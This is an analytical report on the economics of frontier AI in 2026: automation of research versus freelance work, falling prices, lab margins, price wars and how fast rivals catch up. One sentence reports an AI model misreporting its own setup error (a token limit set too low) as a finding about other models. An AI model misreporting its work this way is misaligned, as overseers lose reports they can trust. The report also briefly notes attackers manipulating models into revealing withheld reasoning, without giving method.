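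So far, AI has sped up AI research before displacing many workers. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites METR, an independent evaluation organisation that spent three months inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Erdil and Barnett had pointed out that earlier tools for automating parts of research, including programming, brought only marginal gains, but that is now a weaker reason to expect little from automating AI research.

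Companies attributed just over 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to a count cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. This is less than 0.1% of American jobs. The count misses companies that didn't mention AI, and may include some that blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Still, it doesn't seem to show the disruptive waves of automation that Erdil and Barnett expected to come first.

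But their prediction was about AI taking over research completely, and that hasn't happened either. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models some of Epoch AI's regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the requirements for human employees. A person would still have had to reject or revise the result of every task.

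The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including newer versions of the two leading models, and found that none met the standard for employees.

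These results support Erdil and Barnett's claim that a researcher's whole job is hard to automate. But a lab can gain a lot from automating part of it. If AI did half of a researcher's work almost instantly, the researcher could finish projects twice as fast. AI research could therefore speed up earlier than most fields, even if it is among the last to be fully automated.

### Results on paid freelance work

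The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do ordinary paid work from start to finish. It contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The fields include architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. Human judges compare each AI result with the professional's, and an agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good.

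When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Part of the early improvement came from better software around the models, including a second agent that criticised the first one's work. But AI still became much better at ordinary projects in about a year, without first taking over research completely. This fits Erdil and Barnett's picture better than the job figures do.

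A higher success rate also lowers the cost of each acceptable result. Suppose each attempt costs $100 in computing. (The test allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5.) At a success rate of 15.8%, each acceptable result would cost about $630, slightly more than the average project was worth. At 41.3%, it would cost about $240, less than half the average but still more than the median of $200. Checking the results would add to the cost, though a real client could reduce it by choosing suitable projects and asking for corrections.

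Checking this kind of work is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was crude. To notice this, a judge had to open the 3D model in design software, which AI still does unreliably. So labs can't yet train AI on this kind of work as easily as on work that a computer can grade, which supports Patel's explanation of why AI research might be automated early.

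The projects that took people longest weren't the hardest for AI. For example, current models can't transcribe music properly, but they can finish in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours. This weakens the assumption that an AI capable of research must already be able to do simpler jobs.

A high score on the index wouldn't mean that AI could replace most workers. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects, unlike most jobs, are well defined and relatively self-contained. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but notes that using a computer is only one part of most jobs.

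Physical work is further from automation, mainly because of the cost of robots. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, and that these tasks make up 34% of working hours. But robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks, and that share would take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices fell at their past rate.

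These figures imply that physical tasks take up about 45% of working hours. If labs could sell AI only for the other 55%, and pay were proportional to hours, the market would still be about 11 times as large as all pay for research. Erdil and Barnett's comparison of market sizes therefore still favours broad automation, though by a smaller margin.

### Why research could still pay better

Research at an AI lab can improve nearly everything the lab sells. Suppose a lab earns $50 billion a year from 100 kinds of work, $500 million from each. A team that adapts the model to one kind of work and raises revenue there by 30% adds $150 million a year, while a team that finds a training method that raises revenue from all 100 kinds by 1% adds $500 million. Patel gives the example of reasoning models, which labs first developed on school mathematics and simple coding problems and which then proved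 useful in many other fields.

Research gains can also build on one another, because an AI that finds a better training method helps to produce a better AI researcher. Automating ordinary work, such as settling invoices, doesn't directly improve the next AI, but it earns money that the lab can spend on chips and research, so it can also speed up progress.

The best models may not earn the most in the markets with the largest wage bills. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, point out that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2, and expect AI's impact to become even more uneven. Their benchmark leaves out industries like government and real estate, and concentrates on areas such as chip design, trading, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. A slightly better chip design might be worth millions of dollars, but slightly improving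 an expense report is worth almost nothing. If a cheap open-weight model can write the expense report, a frontier lab may earn little from that market however many people work in it.

Erdil and Barnett measure value by economic output. A cure for cancer could benefit people far more than it raised output, and most of that benefit would never become anyone's revenue. AI's greatest benefits to human welfare could therefore come from research, even if Erdil and Barnett are right about where labs would make their money.

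Erdil now expects faster progress than he once did. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that he expected AI to take at least 30–35 years to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expected 10–15 years. By November 2026, Erdil was working at Google DeepMind, and his median date for full automation was 2040. That month, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios about advanced AI.

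Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether AI could keep making itself much better with a roughly fixed amount of computing power. Erdil thought there was a 10–20% chance of this in the next three years, because he didn't think the evidence justified a higher estimate. Kokotajlo thought it was more likely than not.

Even Erdil's estimate could justify a large bet on automating research. Suppose the first lab to achieve a breakthrough this way would earn $1 trillion, and there is a 10% chance that such a breakthrough is possible. If five equally good labs compete, each has a 2% chance of winning, which has an expected value of $20 billion. Automating research could also pay without a breakthrough, by making the next model cheaper to develop.

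### How price competition changes the comparison

Erdil and Barnett argue that companies capture little of the value of their research, but they don't consider that competition between labs can also leave companies with little of the value of ordinary automation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that by early 2026, generative AI was worth $172 billion a year more to American consumers than they paid for it.

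Suppose a lab sells 4 billion tasks a year and can afford one of two $1 billion projects. The first adapts its model to a new kind of office work and adds a billion tasks a year. The second improves the model, so customers will pay $0.50 more for each of the existing 4 billion tasks until rivals catch up. The table shows the lab's gain in the first year, before subtracting the cost of the project.

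| Margin per task | Rivals match the better model after | Gain from new work | Gain from better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | A year | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| $1 | A year | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $1 | Three months | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Nothing | Three months | Nothing | $0.5 billion |

The new work is the better choice when margins are high, as Erdil and Barnett would expect. Lower prices make research more attractive, but only if rivals are slow to copy. If rivals catch up in three months, the better model doesn't recover its cost at any margin in the table, and with no margin the lab shouldn't fund either project.

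Lock-in could make the new work profitable even when rivals had equally good models. If the lab sold the work through digital workers and could charge $1 per task above its costs, it would gain $1 billion a year, minus any discounts it gave to win the customers. A price war could therefore push labs towards ordinary automation after all.

Prices have less effect on whether a lab should use AI for its own research. If AI cuts the cost of developing the next model from $3 billion to $2 billion, the lab saves $1 billion whether it sells a task for $5 or $2, as long as it would still develop the model at the $2 price.

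Lower prices can make automated research cheaper. If the price of a task falls from $5 to $2, a lab gives up $2 of revenue instead of $5 each time it moves one task's worth of computing from customers to research. A price war could therefore lead a lab to use more of its computing for research. But with no profit from its customers, the lab would have to rely on investors to pay for that computing.

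## How close prices have come to costs

AI prices have fallen faster than those of almost any earlier technology, but that doesn't show that labs sell at marginal cost. A price can fall because competition reduces the seller's margin or because the product has become cheaper to supply. Suppose a lab charges $5 to settle an invoice and spends $2 doing it. If the price and the cost both fall by 90%, the lab still charges 2.5 times its cost.

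| | Price | Marginal cost | Gross margin | Earned per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $5.00 | $2.00 | 60% | $3.00 |
| Price and cost both fall by 90% | $0.50 | $0.20 | 60% | $0.30 |
| Price falls by 90%, cost by 75% | $0.50 | $0.50 | 0% | Nothing |

Customers can't tell the last two rows apart, but the lab can. Even with an unchanged margin, it has to sell ten times as much to earn what it did before.

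Buyers now pay much less than they did last year for the same level of ability, but they may pay as much as ever for the best model available.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) gives the highest estimate of how fast prices are falling. It found that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Emberson and Roodman worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess.

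In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam, for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall in price. The dates suggest this comparison uses Luna's price after OpenAI cut it by 80% on July 30, 2026. At the old price, the fall would have been about 145-fold.

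Prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They suggest that a lab can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, before competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, part of the early fall is a shrinking margin, but the study can't show how much because it tracks only what users pay, not what labs spend.

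Other methods produce lower estimates of how fast prices have fallen. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 list prices with an ability scale based on 64 benchmarks, and found a fall of only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The table compares these results with those of Zhang and colleagues, who used data from the OpenRouter marketplace.

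| What the study measured | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score (Emberson and Roodman) | 92% fall |
| Price of reaching a benchmark score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 80–90% fall |
| Price per token for a given ability, weighted by use (Zhang and colleagues) | 71% fall |
| List price per token for a given ability (Zhu) | 40% fall |
| Average price paid per token on OpenRouter (Zhang and colleagues) | 17% fall |
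| List price of a model that stays on sale (Zhu) | 7% fall |
| Average list price of the models on sale (Zhu) | 7% rise |

Much of the disagreement is about which price to count. Suppose ten equally good models cost $1 each and an eleventh appears at 10 cents. The cheapest price falls by 90%, but the average falls by only 8%. Emberson and Roodman measure what a buyer could save by always switching to the best bargain. Zhu measures something closer to the typical listed price, and the estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 10% to 59%.

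Zhu also couldn't show that the price of a completed task had fallen. Newer models may use more tokens per task, which would offset some of the fall in price per token. But Zhu had suitable data for only 14 of the 87 models among Emberson and Roodman's cheapest options, so Zhu's analysis doesn't refute their result.

The last two rows show more about how labs compete. Until mid-2026, labs rarely cut the price of a model once it was on sale. Instead, they released a better one at a similar price, and customers moved to it. Zhang and colleagues found that list prices changed in only 3.5% of the weeks they observed. When the price of a heavily used model did change, it went up as often as down. The two labs in the Bertrand example, by contrast, kept cutting the price of the same product.

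### The price of the best model

Prices for the best models have not fallen much. In June 2026, OpenAI charged $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written for GPT-5.6 Sol, the same as for its predecessor. In September it charged $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, its new best model. Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for Fable 5 in June and for Fable 5.1 in September.

Prices of cheaper models have moved differently from those of more expensive models. Du (2026) estimated in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the token price of economy models halves every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years.

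A lab can charge a high price for the best model only briefly, though, often because the same lab releases a cheaper model that performs about as well. On September 29, less than four weeks after Astra appeared, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at a fifth of Astra's price. The programmer Max Woolf, who tried both, found their performance comparable. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 performed at the level of Fable 5.1, which was three weeks old and cost two and a half times as much per token.

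### The price cuts of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices repeatedly between June and September 2026. The table follows the timeline of their announcements in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). The third price is the lower rate labs charge for rereading text they have already processed and stored. An agent rereads the whole conversation at every step.

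| Date | Announcement | Dollars per million tokens read / written / reread |
|---|---|---|
| June 26 | OpenAI announces GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 / 30 / 0.50 |
| June 26 | OpenAI announces GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 / 6 / 0.10 |
| June 30 | Anthropic announces Sonnet 5 at a temporary launch price | 2 / 10 / 0.20 |
| July 24 | Anthropic announces Opus 5 | 5 / 25 / 0.50 |
| July 30 | OpenAI cuts the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% | 0.20 / 1.20 / 0.02 |
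| August 10 | Anthropic makes Sonnet 5's launch price permanent | 2 / 10 / 0.20 |
| August 21 | OpenAI discounts GPT-5.6 Sol for three months | 4 / 20 / 0.40 |
| September 1 | Anthropic announces Fable 5.1, with rereading 75% cheaper than for Fable 5 | 10 / 50 / 0.25 |
| September 3 | OpenAI announces GPT-6 Astra | 10 / 50 / 1 |
| September 22 | OpenAI announces GPT-6 Sol | 2 / 10 / 0.20 |
| September 22 | OpenAI announces GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 / 0.50 / 0.01 |
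| September 22 | Anthropic announces Opus 5.5 | 4 / 20 / 0.20 |
| September 29 | OpenAI announces GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 / 10 / 0.10 |

In October, Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, a small model that was about 75% cheaper to run than Haiku 4.5, according to eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026).

Some of what happened is hard to see in price lists. Sonnet 5 never became cheaper, but Anthropic dropped a planned price increase eleven days after the Luna cut. The fall in the price of rereading is easy to overlook, but Woolf estimates that it made Fable 70–75% cheaper for coding agents, on the basis that rereading accounts for nearly all of their token spending.

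That estimate is probably too high. Anthropic cut the prices of reading and writing by 20% and the price of rereading by 60% for Opus 5.5, and says the model costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5. If both models use the same number of tokens, rereading must make up about half of the bill. At that share, the Fable cut would have saved users a little under 40%.

#### Cheaper serving

Both labs say they are passing on savings. Anthropic announced that "Opus 5.5 requires less compute to serve than Opus 5", and OpenAI attributed the price of GPT-6 Sol and Luna to better caching and inference. Labs have an obvious incentive to say this, but it is plausible for new models, which they can design to run cheaply.

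It is harder to believe for the 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI had announced only 34 days earlier. If the cost of running Luna hadn't changed, OpenAI could still sell it above cost only if its gross margin had started above 80%. A margin of 85%, Anthropic's average for the first half of the year, would have dropped to 25%. So either Luna's launch price was far above cost, or OpenAI made it much cheaper to run within five weeks, or OpenAI was willing to lose money on it.

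#### Open-weight rivals

Luna had a clear competitor in V4 Flash, a small open-weight model that DeepSeek had released in April at $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.28 per million written. Luna originally cost seven times as much for reading and 21 times as much for writing. OpenAI illustrated its price cut with a chart of quality against cost per task, and Woolf points out that at the old price Luna would have lost to another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro.

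But DeepSeek's price was a promotion. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Flash in August, once the model had become popular. So the price that put pressure on OpenAI was probably set partly to win customers, rather than simply to match DeepSeek's marginal cost.

The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks open-weight models are less of a threat to frontier labs than they appear. He argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that the labs are also making each level of ability cheaper, so they compete on price as well as quality. This helps explain how OpenAI could match DeepSeek's prices. Whether OpenAI can profit at those prices depends on whether it can run such models for less than the companies that host DeepSeek's.

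#### A bid for customers

The timing suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic were also responding to each other. They launched cheaper models on the same day in September, and OpenAI initially limited its discount on Sol to three months, which is easier to explain as a promotion than as a lasting fall in costs. In an interview for *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026), Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business payments company Ramp, described the competition as a price war that reduces both labs' ability to profit from AI.

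A lab with weak or unpopular models would also have to charge less, even if nobody's costs had changed. Woolf calls GPT-6 Sol a dud, and OpenAI replaced it after a week. Mowshowitz writes that users disliked Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter.

Cheaper serving is probably the better explanation for Opus 5.5's price cut, and pressure from DeepSeek for Luna's. The labs' best models became cheaper too, but by less. Anthropic cut Fable's price for rereading but not for reading or writing. OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 Sol's prices by between a fifth and a third two weeks before it announced Astra.

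### How much of the price labs keep

Anthropic's gross margin of about 85% is the most direct evidence on the gap between price and cost, but it covers the six months before these cuts. The company has since published some third-quarter figures. The revenue and operating results in the table come from its amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the computing costs from Sacra, and the adjusted margins from Nolan.

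| Anthropic in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing for all purposes, including research | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Share of revenue left after all computing | 52% | 42% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |
| Operating margin | 8% | −3% |

The 42% is a rough lower limit for the gross margin because it counts spending on every chip as a cost of serving paying customers, though many chips were used to train models or run experiments. The limit is rough because serving customers also involves some costs besides computing. So even in the quarter when the price war began, Anthropic's average price was well above what it spent on computing for customers.

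The operating margin counts nearly all other costs, such as research, salaries and sales. The third-quarter operating loss of $567 million includes a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted margin leaves out this charge and pay in shares. Pay in shares is a real cost to the owners, so the adjusted margin somewhat overstates how profitable the business is. Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, but $21.9 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, which has nothing to do with the price of AI.

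Anthropic blames the fall in its adjusted margin mainly on expensive short-term computing. Lower prices also contributed. If customers had bought the same amount at the second quarter's prices, the extra $600 million would have raised the adjusted margin from 15% to about 18%. But they would probably have bought less at those prices, and some of the newer models cost less to run.

OpenAI's reported costs for 2025, by contrast, were 2.6 times its revenue. Those costs include research, training and serving people who use ChatGPT for free, so the ratio doesn't mean that OpenAI sold tokens below cost. OpenAI's net loss was roughly $40 billion larger than its operating loss, a difference that Cape Fear Advisors also attributes to revaluing convertible and similar instruments.

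Free users can make gross margins hard to compare. Suppose a lab has 20 users who each cost it $1 a month, and only one of them pays, at $20 a month. If the lab includes the cost of serving all 20 users in its cost of sales, its gross margin is zero. If it counts the $19 spent on free users as marketing instead, its gross margin is 95%. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so this choice matters much more for OpenAI than for a lab that sells mainly to businesses.

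Sales through cloud companies cause a similar problem. Suppose a customer pays Amazon or Google $100 to use a lab's model, the cloud company keeps $20, and serving the customer costs the lab $15. The lab is left with $65, but it could report any of three gross margins depending on how it does the accounts.

| How the lab treats the cloud company's $20 | Revenue | Cost of serving | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
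| As a selling expense | $100 | $15 | 85% |
| As a cost of serving the customer | $100 | $35 | 65% |
| By leaving it out of revenue | $80 | $15 | 81% |

Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) recommended judging Anthropic by its net revenue and a gross margin that includes all relevant costs. The middle row is the most useful for judging whether price equals marginal cost, because the lab has to pay the cloud company for each extra sale.

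The prices of open-weight models give another rough check on margins. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, and these hosts have no training costs to recover, so their prices should be close to cost. Demirer and colleagues put these prices about 90% below those of comparable closed models. If both kinds of model cost the same to run, closed models would have a gross margin of about 90%, not far from what Anthropic reported. But closed models may well be larger or faster, in which case their true margin is lower.

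### Scarce computing

The essay *Up the Stack* argues that high margins could be a temporary result of scarce computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier.

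Labs can increase capacity in ways other than adding chips. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because memory and the connections between chips also improved. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could also gain capacity by outbidding other users, since together they used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

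Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter, which made an extra request more expensive to serve than the average one. If average serving costs were still 15% of the price, this computing would have had to be nearly seven times as expensive as average for an extra request to cost as much as the customer paid. If prices had fallen by 40% with no change in costs, the multiple would have been four. Anthropic calls the computing "significantly" more expensive without giving a figure, so a gap between price and marginal cost probably remained.

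A lab with no spare chips can also serve an extra customer by doing less research. The cost of the request is then the value of the research it gives up. If Anthropic values its research highly enough, the price may be close to this broader marginal cost even though the gross margin is 85%. This can't be determined from a lab's accounts, because they record what it paid for a chip but not what else it could have done with it.

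The shortage makes the price cuts more surprising. A lab that is using all its chips gains little by attracting more customers unless it can serve each one with less computing. This supports Anthropic's explanation of the price of Opus 5.5. If the new model needs 40% less computing per task, for example, the same chips can do two-thirds more tasks, and Anthropic may have to lower the price to sell all of that extra capacity.

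More computing capacity is coming. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, almost entirely for computing and infrastructure, compared with the roughly $40 billion a year it was spending on computing at its third-quarter rate. Nolan reports that it plans to replace short-term computing with cheaper capacity of its own. Anthropic will owe most of the $69.8 billion even if demand falls short, in which case it will have a much stronger reason to cut prices than it had in 2026.

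### Market shares

Sales are concentrated in a few models, but the leaders can change very quickly. On OpenRouter, the ten largest paid models account for 88% of revenue in a typical week, according to Zhang and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue in early 2025, but four weeks after Anthropic released a successor, it had only about a quarter of that share left. A market with a few sellers in unstable positions could be either an oligopoly or fiercely competitive, so we can't infer much about margins from concentration alone.

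Cheap models have a much larger share of use than of revenue. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens in mid-August, shortly after its price cut, while Opus 5 ranked ninth. But Opus 5 cost 21 to 25 times as much per token, so it could have brought in more revenue with a tenth as many tokens.

The same is true of open-weight models. If they had 30% of tokens, slightly more than Demirer and colleagues found, and cost a tenth as much as closed models, they would account for about 4% of customer spending. That small share could mean either that open-weight models have taken little business from the labs or that they have made a large part of the market almost worthless to any seller. Luna's price cut suggests that the second has begun to happen for simple tasks.

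OpenRouter's customers switch providers more easily than most. Large companies find it harder to switch, but they may pay prices closer to cost because they often negotiate discounts that don't appear on OpenRouter or in published price lists. Anthropic's five largest customers alone provide about a quarter of its revenue.

### What the figures say about competition

In the simple Bertrand case, customers see models as identical, so a lab that raised its price slightly would lose nearly all its customers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a 10% higher price reduces a typical model's use by only about 7%. With a response that small, labs could increase their profits by charging more, which suggests that the estimate is too low or that labs are holding prices down to win customers. The estimate compares different models, and Zhang and colleagues warn that expensive ones may have strengths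 that benchmarks miss, which would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Even so, the estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor to fit the Bertrand case.

Together with Anthropic's margins, this favours Amodei's view that a few labs can charge well above cost, at least for the best models in 2026. The prices of small models are better evidence for the opposite view. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% almost immediately, then halved the reduced price when it released the next version.

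The 13-fold annual fall in the price of ability fits both. Labs that say they are passing on savings could be in almost any kind of market. If costs fell by $1, the three labs in the earlier Cournot example would lower their price by 75 cents, and even a monopolist would lower it by 50 cents. In a Bertrand price war, the price would fall by the full dollar.

Anthropic's small operating profits and losses aren't evidence for either view, because it chose to spend most of its gross profit on research. They are consistent with the argument that competition strengthens the incentive to do research. The pattern of prices is also consistent with it, since only the newest models earn a large premium and a lab has to keep releasing new models to earn it.

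Anthropic's fourth-quarter results should be more informative than its third-quarter results, which include almost none of its largest price cut because it released Opus 5.5 eight days before the quarter ended. If its gross margin is still around 85% in the fourth quarter, lower serving costs probably covered the cut. A much lower margin would suggest that the cut owed more to the price war, unless the cost of short-term computing had risen again.

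## How long a lab can keep the gains from its own research

A lab can charge extra for a new model only until rivals offer one as good. Anthropic's margins in 2026 suggest that this premium can be large. A lab's gains from its own research therefore depend heavily on how fast its advances spread to rivals and whether it can slow that spread.

### How an advance reaches rivals

Labs sometimes publish their inventions, which lets competitors use them. Google researchers described the transformer in 2017, and by about 2018 both Google and OpenAI had built well-known language models on it, according to Jamison and Yu's *Competing for the Future of AI* (2026). Labs now disclose much less about how they train their best models. Even developers who give their models away usually withhold something. None of the 16 notable open releases examined in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included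 the full recipe for its training data.

Researchers also change employers. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A lab can forbid departing researchers to take code or documents, but they still remember which methods worked and which experiments failed, so a rival that hires them can skip most of the methods that don't work.

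Rivals can also learn from a model without knowing how its developer made it. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. Labs do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. But Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service.

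Distillation is cheap compared with research. At 2,000 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens, 16 million answers would cost about $320,000. Training on them costs more, but Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research and development in half a year. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI concluded that distillation had significantly shortened development and lowered training costs for the companies using it.

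A rival that stole a model's weights (its parameters) would save the whole cost of training it. The rival would still need chips to run the model, and the stolen copy would go out of date as fast as the original. On OpenRouter, a frontier model's share of revenue typically halves within twelve weeks. A stolen model is therefore worth most to a rival that can use it to build the next one.

Finally, rivals may make the same discoveries independently. The leading labs run similar experiments on similar chips, and the release of a new kind of model shows everyone that the idea works. It is hard to know how much rivals catch up through rediscovery and how much through copying. Better security would lengthen a lab's lead by making copying harder, but it would do little to slow rivals' own research.

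### What slows rivals down

Labs try to keep their most useful information secret, but some of it leaks. OpenAI's models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI withholds this reasoning because others could use it to reproduce the models' abilities. However, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that from early July 2026 a group had manipulated its models into revealing some of the reasoning.

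Terms of service are weak protection by themselves, since a lab has little hope of enforcing them against a foreign company that uses false accounts. Technical defences may work better. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that new methods seemed to have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90–99%.

A 90–99% cut in the number of exchanges probably reduces the usefulness of distillation by a smaller percentage, because the first tenth of the data probably teaches a model much more than the last tenth. A 90% cut would still leave 1.6 million exchanges out of 16 million. Distillers can also get the data elsewhere. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that buying other people's conversations with a model is much harder to stop than direct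 copying.

A rival that learns all of the leading lab's methods still needs enough computing power to use them. If the leader's chips take one month to train an improved model, a rival with a quarter as many chips would need four months, even if it learned the method on the first day.

If user data improves models a lot, it can protect a lead for longer than a secret method can, because rivals can't get that data without the users.

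### How far behind rivals are

The top labs' leads over one another are short. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model scores highest. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, typically for about seven weeks each, and none kept it for 100 days.

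A lab can stay ahead for longer than any one of its models, though. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, then its o1 led for another 98, so OpenAI stayed in front for more than six months. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a new lead, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. But customers may not pay much extra for a model with such a small lead.

Open-weight models lag further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them with proprietary models on a general index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) cover hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which models interpret photos of IKEA furniture being assembled.

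| Ability | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General (Raschka) | December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking (Lee and Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

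The estimated lag depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI gets an average of four months by treating an open-weight model as having caught up with an older model unless the older one is clearly better. The average is six months if the open-weight model must score higher. The lag also grows between releases. Raschka found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3.

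Different tests can even give different lags for the same period. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the frontier when it appeared in July 2024. But SemiAnalysis found that open-weight models didn't match OpenAI's GPT-4o until December 2024, seven months after its release.

Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. The leading labs may also have better models that they haven't released.

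There is no clear trend in how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months in 2023–25 to four in early 2026, while AISI's range for hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months, but the trends are fitted to too few models to rely on.

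Chinese developers make most of the leading open-weight models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have come closer since then, though that comparison uses a different index. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on December 3.

Once an open-weight model matches a lab's model, the lab can no longer charge much for that level of ability. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28.

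Whether leads this long would pay for the research depends on which rival ends them. In the earlier example with better models, lab A spent $800 million on an improvement that earned it an extra $167 million for each month it stayed ahead. If another top lab caught up in seven weeks, A would earn about $270 million from the improvement and lose money. If the only threat were an open-weight model seven months behind, A would earn about $1.2 billion and make a profit.

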